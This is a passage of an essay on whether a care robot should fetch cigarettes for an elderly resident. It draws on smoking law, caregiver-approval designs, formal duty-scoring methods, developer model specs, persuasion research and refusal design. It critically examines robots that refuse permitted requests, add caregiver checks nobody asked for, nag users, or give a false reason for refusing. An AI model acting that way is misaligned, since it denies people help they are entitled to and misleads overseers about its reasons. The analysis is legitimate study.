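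If Mohammed needs someone to push his wheelchair to the garden and stay with him while he smokes, a robot could do it without exposing a carer to his smoke. A home that tries to protect its staff by stopping the robot from carrying cigarettes might expose them to more smoke, since residents will ask staff instead.

Fire is a stronger reason for caution. A resident with weak hands may drop a lit cigarette on a blanket, and some skin creams soak into fabric and make it burn faster. Oxygen makes cloth and hair burn fiercely, and it lingers in them after the supply is off, so oxygen services often advise patients to wait at least 20 minutes before going near a flame. A robot that brought a lighter to a man who had just taken off his oxygen mask would endanger everyone on the corridor, even if he accepted the risk for himself.

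Because these reasons depend on the place, the answer for a settled smoker changes with where he means to smoke.

| Where he means to smoke | Who else is at risk | House rule against it? | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day room | Neighbours and staff | Yes | Decline while he means to smoke there |
| The home's smoking room | Other smokers, and any carer who goes in | No | Fetch the cigarettes |
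| A garden bench, if the rule covers only the building | Almost nobody | No | Fetch the cigarettes |
| His own house, where he lives alone | Nobody, unless he shares a wall with neighbours | No | Fetch the cigarettes |
| Anywhere near an oxygen supply | Everyone nearby | Almost certainly, in a care home | Keep the lighter away and explain why |

If the home has a smoking room, the robot can no longer say that nobody may smoke here, which is the reason Paster and colleagues wrote for it. If the resident lives alone, there is no house rule unless he makes one, and only his own health could justify a refusal. A smoking room changes much less for the resident who wants to stop, because the case for refusing him rested on his own resolution.

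### The law on smoking in care homes

English law largely lets the care home decide whether residents may smoke indoors. The Health Act 2006 made enclosed workplaces smoke-free, but regulations made in 2007 let the person in charge of a care home set aside bedrooms, or rooms used only for smoking, where adult residents may smoke. Such a room needs solid walls from floor to ceiling, a clear sign, self-closing doors, and ventilation that does not lead into smoke-free parts of the building. A home doesn't have to provide one, so it may also ban indoor smoking completely.

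A private house does not become smoke-free because a care worker provides personal care there, so Mohammed could smoke in his living room. The worker's employer would still have a duty to protect her health and might ask him not to smoke before her visits. Britain's generational ban on tobacco sales covers only people born in 2009 or later, so it would not affect a man of his age.

American nursing homes that take money from Medicare or Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, must follow federal regulations. These require each home to have a smoking policy that takes non-smokers into account, and they give residents the right to make choices about the parts of their life in the home that matter to them. Federal guidance for inspectors applies both rules to smoking bans: a home that bans smoking must still give current residents a place to smoke, but it can apply the ban to people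 who move in later if it tells them on admission. The fire code for these homes forbids smoking in rooms where anyone uses or stores oxygen. State rules govern assisted-living homes instead.

Suppose Mohammed's home introduced its smoking ban after he moved in. In an American nursing home, the manager would have to find him a place to smoke, so a robot would be wrong to apply the ban to every resident. In England he would have no equivalent protection.

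The Court of Appeal's ruling in *R (N) v Secretary of State for Health* (2009) did not give him one either. Patients at Rampton, a high-security psychiatric hospital, challenged a ban that in practice left them nowhere to smoke, because security prevented them from going outside freely. They relied on article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home. A majority of the court held that smoking was not close enough to a person's identity for article 8 to protect it at Rampton, and that health and security would have justified the ban anyway.

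The UK Supreme Court was more receptive to article 8 in a Scottish case, *McCann v State Hospitals Board for Scotland* (2017). It accepted that a secure hospital could stop patients from smoking in its grounds, but ruled that the hospital had acted unlawfully by banning them from possessing tobacco and searching them for it, because it had not followed the safeguards in mental health legislation. Both cases concerned detained patients, so neither settles what a care home may do. The distinction between smoking and possessing tobacco still matters for Mohammed, because a rule against smoking indoors gives nobody the authority to keep his bag from him.

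### When a house ban is itself paternalistic

A manager who bans smoking only to protect the neighbours is not being paternalistic by Gerald Dworkin's definition, because she isn't acting for the smokers' good. But managers usually have several motives and may not know which matters most.

The scope of the smoking ban hints at the manager's reasons. Protecting the neighbours' air explains a ban inside the building but not on a bench at the far end of the garden, so she must have another reason there, such as the cost of supervising people outside or a wish to make residents healthier. She could defend an even broader ban on keeping cigarettes as a way to stop people from secretly smoking in bed, which is a real fire risk, but she could remove most of that risk by keeping the lighters at the front desk.

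She could also ask herself whether she would keep the ban if cigarettes harmed only smokers. If so, she has a paternalistic reason for it, even if she has others. If not, the ban is meant to protect other people, and she should be willing to relax it wherever they are safe.

A resident who signs the contract arguably consents to the ban if he knew about it and had a choice of homes. That argument is weaker if the only other home with a vacancy is fifty miles from his wife, and it doesn't apply if he moved in before the ban. The American guidance seems to rest on similar reasoning, since a newcomer can still look elsewhere but an existing resident would have to leave his home.

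A vote by the residents would not remove the problem either. If 30 of 40 residents vote to make the garden smoke-free because they want help quitting, the ban is not paternalistic towards them, since they chose to bind themselves. But it also binds the other ten, who may include a smoker who does not want to quit and voted against it. The ban is still paternalistic towards him if its purpose is to improve his health, although he may find it easier to accept from neighbours who smoke than from a manager.

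### Checking with a caregiver

*Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) describes a request much like Mohammed's, in which a diabetic resident asks a robot for candy. Stegner and Mutlu propose that the robot tell the resident it has to check with the caregiver, then ask the caregiver about this request and how to handle similar ones. Over time the robot would learn what each resident may have and ask less often, although some safety rules might never change.

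The researchers based their design on a study of seven caregivers at one facility in the American Midwest, which had 85 independent-living apartments and 60 for assisted living. They watched some of them at work and interviewed five. All but one wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One thought that a nurse manager should program its priorities and that staff should double-check meals for residents on special diets. Another recalled a resident who had said she wanted somebody to kill her, and pointed out that a robot must not do everything people ask.

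That last example shows that a robot needs some limits, but not that candy should be one of them. Stegner and Mutlu also give two versions of their proposal. In the discussion, the robot asks the caregiver when a request doesn't fit the resident's prescribed care. In the summary of guidelines, it clears residents' requests with caregivers before acting on them, which could include a request for a cardigan. They acknowledge that they didn't ask residents or families, who might have objected to the second version.

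Referring requests to staff also takes time. In assisted living, Stegner and Mutlu saw residents left waiting while staff dealt with interruptions. One caregiver explained that staff put tasks such as toileting first, although small things are "super important" to residents. The facility had at least one caregiver for every ten assisted-living residents. As an invented example, if the robot refers three requests a day from each of ten residents to the same caregiver, and each request takes her two minutes, she spends an hour a day on them. She will usually deal with a request for a cigarette last. If the robot does nothing until she answers, Mohammed may wait all afternoon even though nobody decided to refuse him.

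The proposal is easier to defend if the robot asks the caregiver for facts and not for permission. She may know that Mohammed started on oxygen this morning, or that the other resident in the garden has a chest infection. These facts could change what the robot should do, and Mohammed may not know them. But if the robot asks whether Mohammed may smoke, it gives her a decision that belongs to him when he has capacity and nobody else is at risk. The same is true of a diabetic who understands what candy does to her blood sugar. The caregiver can advise her, but if the robot withholds the candy until the caregiver agrees, the resident has to follow that advice.

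The resident who wants to stop smoking may want the robot to ask the nurse, if he has told her his plans and agreed that the robot may involve her. For the resident who lacks capacity, the robot has to involve someone, and the nurse is usually the best person available.

### Relatives and roles

Families may want control as well. Stegner and Mutlu describe an earlier trial of a home robot called Hector, which older people with cognitive impairments found useful and enjoyable. Their relatives wanted to set it up and control it themselves.

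Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) describes JEEVES, a household robot that four graduate students designed for a competition. JEEVES was meant to act as an extension of the mother, so it would not deliver alcohol when she was out. One judge asked what would happen if the mother was drunk and made a bad decision. Another question was what the robot should do if a second adult had bought it with her. Most people in a public poll also disliked the assumption that her choices were always good.

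Mohammed's daughter has less authority than that mother. Under English law, being his child gives her no power to make decisions for him. Even if he has signed a lasting power of attorney for his health and welfare, she can use it only for decisions he can't make himself. If she tells the robot not to bring him cigarettes, the robot should treat this as her opinion. But if he has asked her to help him quit, she may be passing on his own instruction.

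The daughter might answer that she paid for the robot. Ownership does give her some say, since nobody could make her carry the cigarettes herself, and she could have bought a robot that doesn't fetch things. But if she gave it to her father to do what his legs used to do, she can hardly keep a veto over where he goes with it.

Isaac Asimov's fictional second law of robotics requires robots to obey any human, whatever their role, unless the order would lead to someone's harm. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* accepts Asimov's laws for a care robot whose main goal is to keep an elderly person safe, but defends people's freedom to harm themselves. Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed a different second law, which Paster and colleagues cite: "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." Under this rule, a nurse can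 order the robot to bring a resident's medical file, but another resident's visitor can't.

The rule works well when everyone agrees what a role includes. For example, a hospital robot could ask a junior nurse to have a senior colleague confirm an unusual order. But Mohammed has two roles in the care home. He is a patient whose treatment is the staff's responsibility, and he is also a man at home asking for his own bag, which nobody there has the seniority to overrule. The rule doesn't specify which role counts when he asks for cigarettes, so a designer can't use it to decide whether the robot should consult the nurse or simply fetch the cigarettes.

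### A formal method for conflicting rules

Some researchers have tried to settle such conflicts by calculation. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and must decide whether to tell the parents, the police or nobody. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply rules, and each rule serves certain values. The system uses a ranking of these values to compare the sets of rules that are compatible with each other. When the ranking puts legality first and health last, the system calls the police under one of the paper's two methods of comparison.

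The same ranking puts autonomy above health, so it would probably favour fetching cigarettes for a man who lives alone. Liao and colleagues assumed this ranking for the example, and dropped the idea of a fixed ranking in a later version because people may not agree on one.

That version appears in *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023). It distinguishes rules that create duties, rules that define what something counts as, and rules that grant permissions. When they conflict, facts and definitions override duties. Permissions also override duties, because this version uses them for exceptions. If two duties conflict, each defeats the other.

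We can try the method on Mohammed with four invented rules. He has asked for his cigarettes, he has lung disease, and he is going to an enclosed, marked room that the manager has set aside.

| Who supplies it | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammed | When I ask for something of mine, fetch it | Duty to fetch |
| Manufacturer | Do not bring tobacco to a user with lung disease | Duty not to fetch |
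| The law | An enclosed, marked room that the manager has set aside counts as a smoking room | Definition |
| Care home | The robot may bring tobacco to someone using a smoking room | Permission to fetch |

The advisor goes through up to four levels and stops at the first one where no conflict between duties remains.

1. It considers each party's rules separately. Mohammed's create a duty to fetch and the manufacturer's a duty not to. The home's permission has no effect yet, because nothing in the home's own rules establishes that the room counts as a smoking room.
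2. It puts all the resulting arguments together. The two duties defeat each other, which leaves two equally defensible answers.
3. It combines the rules themselves. The legal definition now makes the room a smoking room, and this activates the home's permission. The permission defeats the manufacturer's duty, so Mohammed's duty stands and the robot fetches the cigarettes.
4. If there were still a conflict, it would use special rules that rank the parties according to the circumstances.

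If he lives alone, there is no care home to grant the permission, and the conflict continues to the fourth level. The robot would fetch the cigarettes under a rule that ranks the resident above the manufacturer when nobody else is at risk, but would refuse under a rule that ranks the manufacturer higher when the resident is ill. Liao and colleagues take these ranking rules as given and say that their source depends on the application. Somebody therefore has to decide who ranks above whom before the method can work out what the robot should do.

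Small changes to the other rules matter too. Suppose the care home also permits the robot to decline any request that a nurse has not approved, and no nurse has approved this one. At the second level, that permission defeats Mohammed's duty to fetch, leaving only the manufacturer's duty. Since the conflict is gone, the advisor instructs the robot to refuse without reaching the third level, where the smoking room would have counted in Mohammed's favour. The manager may have meant only to give the robot some discretion, but the effect of her rule is that Mohammed's request is refused.

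This method lets the robot explain its decision. The system in *Building Jiminy Cricket* already stated which arguments defeated which, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests that argumentation may make decisions easier to explain. Mohammed could learn that the manufacturer's rule about lung disease had defeated his request, and complain to the manufacturer.

Liao and colleagues concede that the parties have to predict which situations will be morally sensitive. A neighbour with asthma has no say in the robot's decision unless someone thought to include her. They also observe that people don't enforce every law to the letter, and ask who would buy a machine that reported every offence. A nurse may ignore a smoking ban when a man smokes by an open window on his ninetieth birthday. A robot that applied the ban without exceptions would make it stricter than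 the manager intended.

### The company that made the AI model

A robot that runs on a language model is also subject to the rules of the model's developer, which usually distinguish between the business that builds a product on the model and the person who uses it. In Mohammed's case, the business would be the robot's manufacturer or the care home.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public rules on 29 October 2026. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. So if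 the manufacturer tells the robot never to carry tobacco, Mohammed probably can't override that by asking.

If the manufacturer has given no such instruction, two of the five values bear on his request. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which favours bringing the bag. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, which counts against bringing it to a man with bad lungs. According to Newsroom America, the new version also explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's view of what someone wants. That could help the resident who said last week that he was quitting, provided the robot doesn't treat the remark as permanent.

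A 2025 version of the Spec had a default that suits this resident. When a request seemed out of line with the user's long-term goals, the model was to point this out briefly and then respect the user's final decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, because several considerations already settle their answers. One such hard case is a capable adult who wants help with something legal that is slowly killing him.

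Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, addresses that case more directly. When someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude has to weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and Anthropic thinks it should generally err on the side of autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. A robot that followed the constitution might express concern once about Mohammed's breathing, then bring him the bag.

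Claude's constitution allows a business to restrict what Claude does for users, but not to turn Claude against users' basic interests. Three instructions from a care home illustrate where that limit might be.

- "Do not carry tobacco." This restricts the help he gets, so Claude would normally follow it, but it should still tell him that it can't help with this, so that he can ask someone else.
- "Tell him the bag is lost." This requires Claude to deceive him against his interests, so it should refuse.
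- "Keep offering gum until he gives up." Much depends on how this works in practice. One offer is harmless, but wearing a man down until he stops asking looks like manipulation.

The first rule helps a resident with a robot less than it helps someone using a chatbot. A person whose chatbot won't help can open another website, but Mohammed may have no one else to ask.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 and had not yet used it in training. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A robot under that code could not evade a tobacco ban by carrying the bag "for the phone" when it knew the bag also held cigarettes. But ranking human control first doesn't determine whether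 the robot should follow Mohammed or the manager when they disagree, since both are human.

### Misalignment with whom?

Roboticists have begun to define misalignment in terms of several people's values. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) call robot behaviour misaligned if it violates the values of human stakeholders or society, even when the user means no harm. They judge behaviour by whether the robot should do it "in the eyes of a stakeholder".

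That definition is broader than Fisac and colleagues' idea of alignment with a single user, and it can leave a robot with no aligned option. Fetching the cigarettes may violate the nurse's values, and refusing violates Mohammed's. Someone still has to decide whose values count. For smoking alone in the garden, his should count for more than hers, because he bears nearly all the risk.

Sinha and colleagues distinguish misalignment from dangers that depend on the situation, such as a blanket on a space heater. A lighter beside an oxygen supply is also a danger of this kind. The distinction is useful in a care home because the robot can keep the lighter away from the oxygen without judging whether Mohammed should smoke.

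They also describe a mismatch between a robot's reasoning and its behaviour, including cases where it does the right thing for the wrong reasons. Paster and colleagues' robot has a related fault: it refuses Mohammed because of his lungs but tells him only about the house rule. A manager who read the transcript would think the robot was enforcing her rule, and would not learn that it would also have refused him in the smoking room.

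Their third category, adversarial actors, covers both attacks on a robot's security and misuse of its abilities. Misuse includes users who test whether a robot will comply with a mildly unsafe request. Mohammed doesn't belong in this category, though a developer could easily put him there, especially if he has learned to say that he wants his phone. He is trying to get his own property from a machine that has given him a reason to hide why he wants it.

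### Measuring respect for a user's agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. Language models score the assistants' answers to simulated requests on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Support was low to moderate overall and differed widely between developers, and more capable models were not consistently better.

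Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, which matters more for Mohammed than the total score. An assistant could score highly by asking good questions and correcting a settled smoker's mistakes about nicotine, yet still press him every afternoon to care more about his health. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so the ranking is out of date, but a high overall score can still hide this problem.

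*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Users tended to rate conversations with potential for distortion more favourably than others, so a care home could not rely on satisfaction surveys to detect it.

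Neither study gave the assistant a body or a manager with a rule against smoking. A test for care robots could repeat Mohammed's request and vary only the instructions and surroundings. In one version the home would allow smoking in the garden, in another it would forbid the robot to carry tobacco, and in a third he would have oxygen beside his chair. If the robot refused as often in the first version as in the third, it would be enforcing a rule that no one at the home had set.

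## What a robot can do besides fetching or refusing

A test that counted only refusals would miss most of what a care robot might do when Mohammed asks for his bag. Mirsky describes mediation, the last of the five steps, as proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command. The table breaks these options down further, roughly in order of how much pressure they put on the resident.

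| Response | What it assumes about his goals | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | His request reflects what he wants on the whole | The settled smoker |
| Comply and inform | The same, but he may lack a fact | Anyone with capacity, when there is something new to tell him |
| Ask | The robot doesn't know his goals | The undecided resident, or anyone the robot has just met |
| Offer an alternative | He wants something that a cigarette is only one way of getting | The undecided resident and the one who wants to stop |
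| Remind | He has a goal that he may have lost sight of | The resident who wants to stop |
| Persuade | He might adopt a goal, or return to one, if he heard good reasons | The undecided resident, if he is willing to talk about it |
| Delay | The wish may pass, and he would be glad if it did | The resident who wants to stop, if he agreed to it |
| Refuse with reasons | Another goal outranks this request | The resident who wants to stop, if he asked for this; sometimes the one who lacks capacity |
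| Tell staff | Somebody else has to decide or help | The resident who lacks capacity |

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz put numbers on part of this order in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*. In one example from their slides, reminding a patient scores 0 for respect for autonomy, warning him scores −1 and notifying someone else scores −2. But the order is only rough. Offering gum once puts less pressure on a resident than refusing does, but offering it eleven times in an afternoon may put more. Telling a nurse may put hardly any pressure on a resident who wanted her to know.

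An alternative helps only if it does what the cigarette would have done. Nicotine gum might help a man in withdrawal, but ordinary chewing gum won't do much because it contains no nicotine. A Cochrane review by Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, *Nicotine replacement therapy versus control for smoking cessation* (2018), found that nicotine replacement products raise the chance of quitting by 50% to 60%. Another, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson and colleagues, 2025), found that nicotine e-cigarettes help about four more people in a hundred to quit than nicotine replacement does. A smoker who doesn't want to quit might also like an e-cigarette, although using one near an oxygen supply is no safer than using a lighter there. If he declines the alternatives, the robot should accept his decision.

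### A robot that learned when to accept a refusal

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson worked out a rule for choosing between some of these responses. Their robot EthEl reminds patients to take medication. In "Robot Be Good" (*Scientific American*, 2010), they describe programming the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can walk to patients, bring them medicine, talk to them and email an overseer, usually a doctor.

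EthEl has three duties: to benefit the patient, prevent harm to him and respect his autonomy. The Andersons treat them as prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that bind unless a weightier one overrides them. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm missing it could do, the most good taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to peak and for the benefit to be lost. As those hours pass, the duties to prevent harm and to benefit the patient grow stronger.

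Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, represent each action as a set of scores for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. In the medication version, scores run from −1 to 1 for preventing harm, −2 to 2 for benefit and −1 to 1 for autonomy. To compare two actions, the program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. If telling the overseer scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, and keeping quiet scores −1 and 1, the differences are 2 and −2.

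Nobody wrote the rule by hand. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, explain how their program learns one from cases.

1. An ethicist describes a case and marks the better of two actions.
2. The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It also reverses the result to make a counterexample.
3. It starts with a rule so general that it fits every case and every counterexample.
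4. It raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the rule no longer fits any counterexample.
5. If a genuine case drops out as well, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

From its medication cases, the program learned to prefer notifying the overseer if any one of these clauses is true:

- notifying does better on preventing harm by at least 1;
- notifying does better on benefit by at least 3;
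- notifying is worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

In this invented example, a painkiller is due at 10:00. If the resident doesn't take it, the harm and the lost benefit both grow steadily for four hours, until the harm reaches its maximum of 1 and the whole benefit of 2 is lost. Telling the nurse always scores 2 lower on autonomy than not telling her.

| Time | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | What the robot does when he says "later" |
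|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Accepts his answer |
| 11:00 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | Accepts his answer |
| 12:00 | 1 | 2 | −2 | Tells the nurse |

At 11:00, telling the nurse scores 0.25 for preventing harm and not telling her scores −0.25, a difference of 0.5. The first clause becomes true at noon. If missing the drug did no harm, the robot would wait until 13:00 to tell her, when the difference in benefit reaches 3. A vitamin tablet with a maximum benefit of 1 could never produce a difference above 2, so the resident could keep refusing it without the robot telling the nurse. The robot times its reminders by a similar comparison, which is not in the table.

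Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, tested their program's rules against the judgments of five ethicists. Each ethicist answered 28 questions on medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, but 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time; without that ethicist, the figure is 85%. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change his mind, which is the subject closest to Mohammed's case. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later ran the approach on a simulated and a real robot for elder care.

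### Trying the rule on cigarettes

The first difficulty is how to describe the harm. If a doctor tells the robot that smoking does its maximum harm after ten years, and harm rises evenly, the difference in harm is about 0.00002 an hour after Mohammed's request. It reaches 1 after five years, when the robot would suddenly tell the nurse about a cigarette much like all the others. If the doctor enters the harm of the whole habit as if it were immediate, the robot tells the nurse the first time Mohammed asks.

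The second difficulty is that harm can win outright. Suppose, generously to Mohammed, that the robot counts his pleasure as the largest possible benefit.

| | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the nurse, don't fetch | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Fetch, don't tell | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | −4 | −2 |

The first clause is true, so the robot tells the nurse. That clause has no condition about benefit or autonomy, so no amount of either could change the result. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a critique by defenders of utilitarianism, combines the same numbers in another reasonable way and reaches the opposite answer. It adds up each action's scores, which gives −2 for telling the nurse and 2 for fetching the cigarettes, so the robot fetches them. The Andersons reject fixed weights of this kind because they have proved that such weights can't capture how the duties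 interact.

An earlier version of the rule would have left the settled smoker alone. As *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* quotes it, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision only if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would do some harm or seriously set back the patient's welfare. The wording in *Scientific American* drops the condition about autonomy and assumes that the patient is a competent adult. Under that wording, his free and informed choice goes unchallenged only if the harm is small.

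The learning method could handle this better than either rule does. The settled smoker and the resident who wants to stop may have identical scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, yet an ethicist might want the robot to fetch cigarettes for one and hold back for the other. Anderson and Anderson designed their program to detect such contradictions and then prompt the ethicist for a finer scale or a feature that distinguishes the cases. Here the ethicist could add whether the resident endorses his wish to smoke, though the robot would still have to find that out.

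The Andersons also hold that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists disagree. Ethicists disagree about fetching cigarettes for a man with bad lungs, so by this standard the robot should leave the decision to someone else. It can't do that by leaving the bag where it is, because that is in effect a refusal. Mohammed is usually the best person to decide.

### Learning one resident's values

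In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) calls the Andersons' approach pioneering but makes three criticisms. First, the approach relies on experts in ethics, although it isn't clear who these experts are, and people in a liberal democracy are free to choose their own idea of a good life. Second, it includes too few values, since it doesn't separate physical health from mental well-being and omits dignity and privacy. Third, once the program has learned its rules, it applies the same ones to every patient, even when patients rank health and independence differently.

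Her alternative starts with interviews to find out which values matter to people who receive care. During a training phase, the robot describes situations in which those values conflict and asks its user what it should do. It uses the answers to build a profile of how the user ranks the values, and adjusts the profile as he comments on its decisions. Someone who cares a lot about autonomy and worries little about accidents would get fewer interruptions.

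This would work well for the settled smoker, who could tell the robot once that he would rather smoke than protect his lungs. It is less suited to the resident who wants to stop. He might rank health first on a calm morning, then scold the robot that afternoon for acting on that ranking. If the robot treats the complaint as a correction to his profile, it will learn to give in after a few cravings. Misselhorn also limits her design to people living at home who can still make basic decisions about their lives, and says it isn't meant for care homes.

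### Persuading, nudging and nagging

Persuasion respects a resident's choice when he can judge the reasons for himself and end the conversation without losing anything. A robot could tell Mohammed that giving up would probably ease his cough, if that is true, and bring the bag if he still wants it. The robot wouldn't respect his choice if it exaggerated the danger, or said his daughter would be heartbroken when she had never mentioned the subject.

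Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people do, is easy to avoid, and doesn't forbid anything or change the incentives much. Putting nicotine gum on the table beside Mohammed's chair is a nudge. Leaving the bag two rooms away may be one for a man who can walk, but not for a man who can't, because he has no easy way to reach it. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that some nudges bypass a person's judgement, and so give someone else more control over his choices even when he keeps all his options. The robot can answer most of this objection to the gum by telling Mohammed why the gum is there.

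ElliQ's designers built persuasion into the product. Under its code of ethics, users are expected to trust and follow many of the robot's unprompted recommendations, and Berlinger and colleagues describe the robot as nudging users towards their own goals. This suits a resident who has told ElliQ that he wants to quit smoking. If a resident doesn't want to quit, ElliQ can't nudge him towards quitting as his own goal unless he agrees to adopt it. The code also limits how many times a day the robot can start an interaction.

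Such a limit matters because reminding a patient too often violates her autonomy, as Scientific American recognises. In the example in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, EthEl reminds a patient called Edith every five minutes for two hours, or 24 times. Each reminder counts as −1 for autonomy, no matter how many came before it. The robot will not take account of the repetition unless a designer makes the penalty grow with each reminder. If the penalty is 1 for the first reminder, 2 for the second and so on, the total for 24 reminders is 300.

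Pressure may also backfire. In an experiment reported in *When Artificial Social Agents Try to Persuade People* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2011), participants read advice on saving energy when using a washing machine. The advice provoked more reactance, the irritated wish to assert one's freedom, when it seemed to come from a more lifelike robot.

A resident can ignore a robot that repeats itself, but repetition becomes coercive when the robot controls something he needs and giving in is the only way to get it or to make the robot stop. A robot that says "I'll bring the bag when you've listened to this" is withholding his own property until he listens. A decent rule would be to raise the subject once, drop it if he says no, and return to it only if he brings it up or the facts change. Older people and carers differ over how much persuasion a robot should try before it gives up, but if a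 resident has said he doesn't want to hear about smoking again, the robot should respect that.

### Trials of chatbots for quitting

A robot that encourages a resident to stop smoking should be able to help him quit. *Effectiveness and Acceptability of Conversational Agents for Smoking Cessation* (He, Balaji and colleagues, 2023) pooled the few randomised trials then available and found that people who used a chatbot were 1.66 times as likely to quit as those in the comparison groups. If a resident had a one in ten chance of quitting alone, an effect of that size would raise it to about one in six.

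In one of the more careful trials, Olano-Espinosa and colleagues (2022) assigned 513 smokers at health centres in Madrid to either a chatbot called Dejal@bot or usual care from doctors and nurses. After six months, tests confirmed that 26.0% of the chatbot group had stopped smoking, compared with 18.8% of the usual-care group. The odds ratio was 1.52 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.31), so the true effect could be anything from nothing to a large benefit.

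Newer chatbots run on large language models and can converse more naturally. Mahmood, Ali and colleagues (2025) built one that uses motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change, and tried it on 106 smokers. A week after a single conversation, their confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers Towards the Decision to Quit*). The study had no control group, and smokers who feel more confident may still not quit. Still, this approach seems the best match for the undecided resident, because it begins by asking him what he thinks of smoking. It is also designed to move him towards quitting, and the robot should tell him so.

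In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback for a chatbot-based smoking cessation intervention* (2025), Albers and colleagues gave 679 smokers and vapers five sessions with a chatbot. Between sessions, each participant had a 20% chance of receiving a message from a human coach. Those who received one put more effort into preparing to quit and were more likely to stay in the programme. This is a reason for a robot to involve a nurse in a resident's attempt to quit, if the resident wants that.

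There is less evidence for physical robots. In a pilot trial with 26 adults, Robinson and colleagues (2020) had a robot coach people who wanted to eat fewer high-calorie snacks, and the participants ate fewer. Snacking is at least a habit that people both enjoy and regret, but the trial was very small.

People who enrol in trials like these usually have some interest in changing, so the results support offering help to residents who want to stop smoking, and perhaps to those who are undecided. They are not evidence that a chatbot could persuade residents who have decided to keep smoking to quit, or that it should try.

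### How to refuse

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz worked out in detail how a robot might decide to reject a command. In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), their robot checks five things before it accepts an instruction:

1. whether it knows how to do what the person asks;
2. whether it is physically able to;
3. whether it can do it now, given its other goals;
4. whether its role obliges it to do this for this person;
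5. whether doing it would break a norm.

The first check that fails also gives the robot its explanation for refusing. Mohammed's robot would probably pass the first three checks. A stranger's request for his bag should fail the fourth. If Mohammed's own request fails, it will be at the fifth. Mirsky notes that Briggs and Scheutz focused on whether to carry out a particular directive, whereas a robot practising intelligent disobedience also considers the plan behind it. Mohammed's robot would have to infer from "bring the bag" that he is going to smoke, and it is most likely to be mistaken in that inference.

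In one demonstration, a small robot standing on a table refuses to walk forward because it would fall off the edge. The person says, "I will catch you," and the robot walks. It had refused because of a fact that the person could change. If Mohammed's robot objects only to smoke in the day room, he should be able to get his bag by saying that he is going to the garden. Paster and colleagues' robot doesn't give him that chance.

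A refusal can also embarrass him. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), used "face" to mean two things people want from others, approval and freedom to act. A refusal to fetch cigarettes threatens both, since it blocks what he wants to do and implies that he was wrong to want it. It is worse in front of other residents, and probably worse still for a man who used to run his own household and now has to ask a machine for his bag.

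A robot can refuse too gently as well as too harshly. Jackson, Wen and Williams found in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019) that people liked a robot less when the force of its refusal didn't match the seriousness of what it was refusing to do. A robot could reasonably be blunt about a lighter beside an oxygen supply, but the same tone about a cigarette in the garden would sound like a telling-off.

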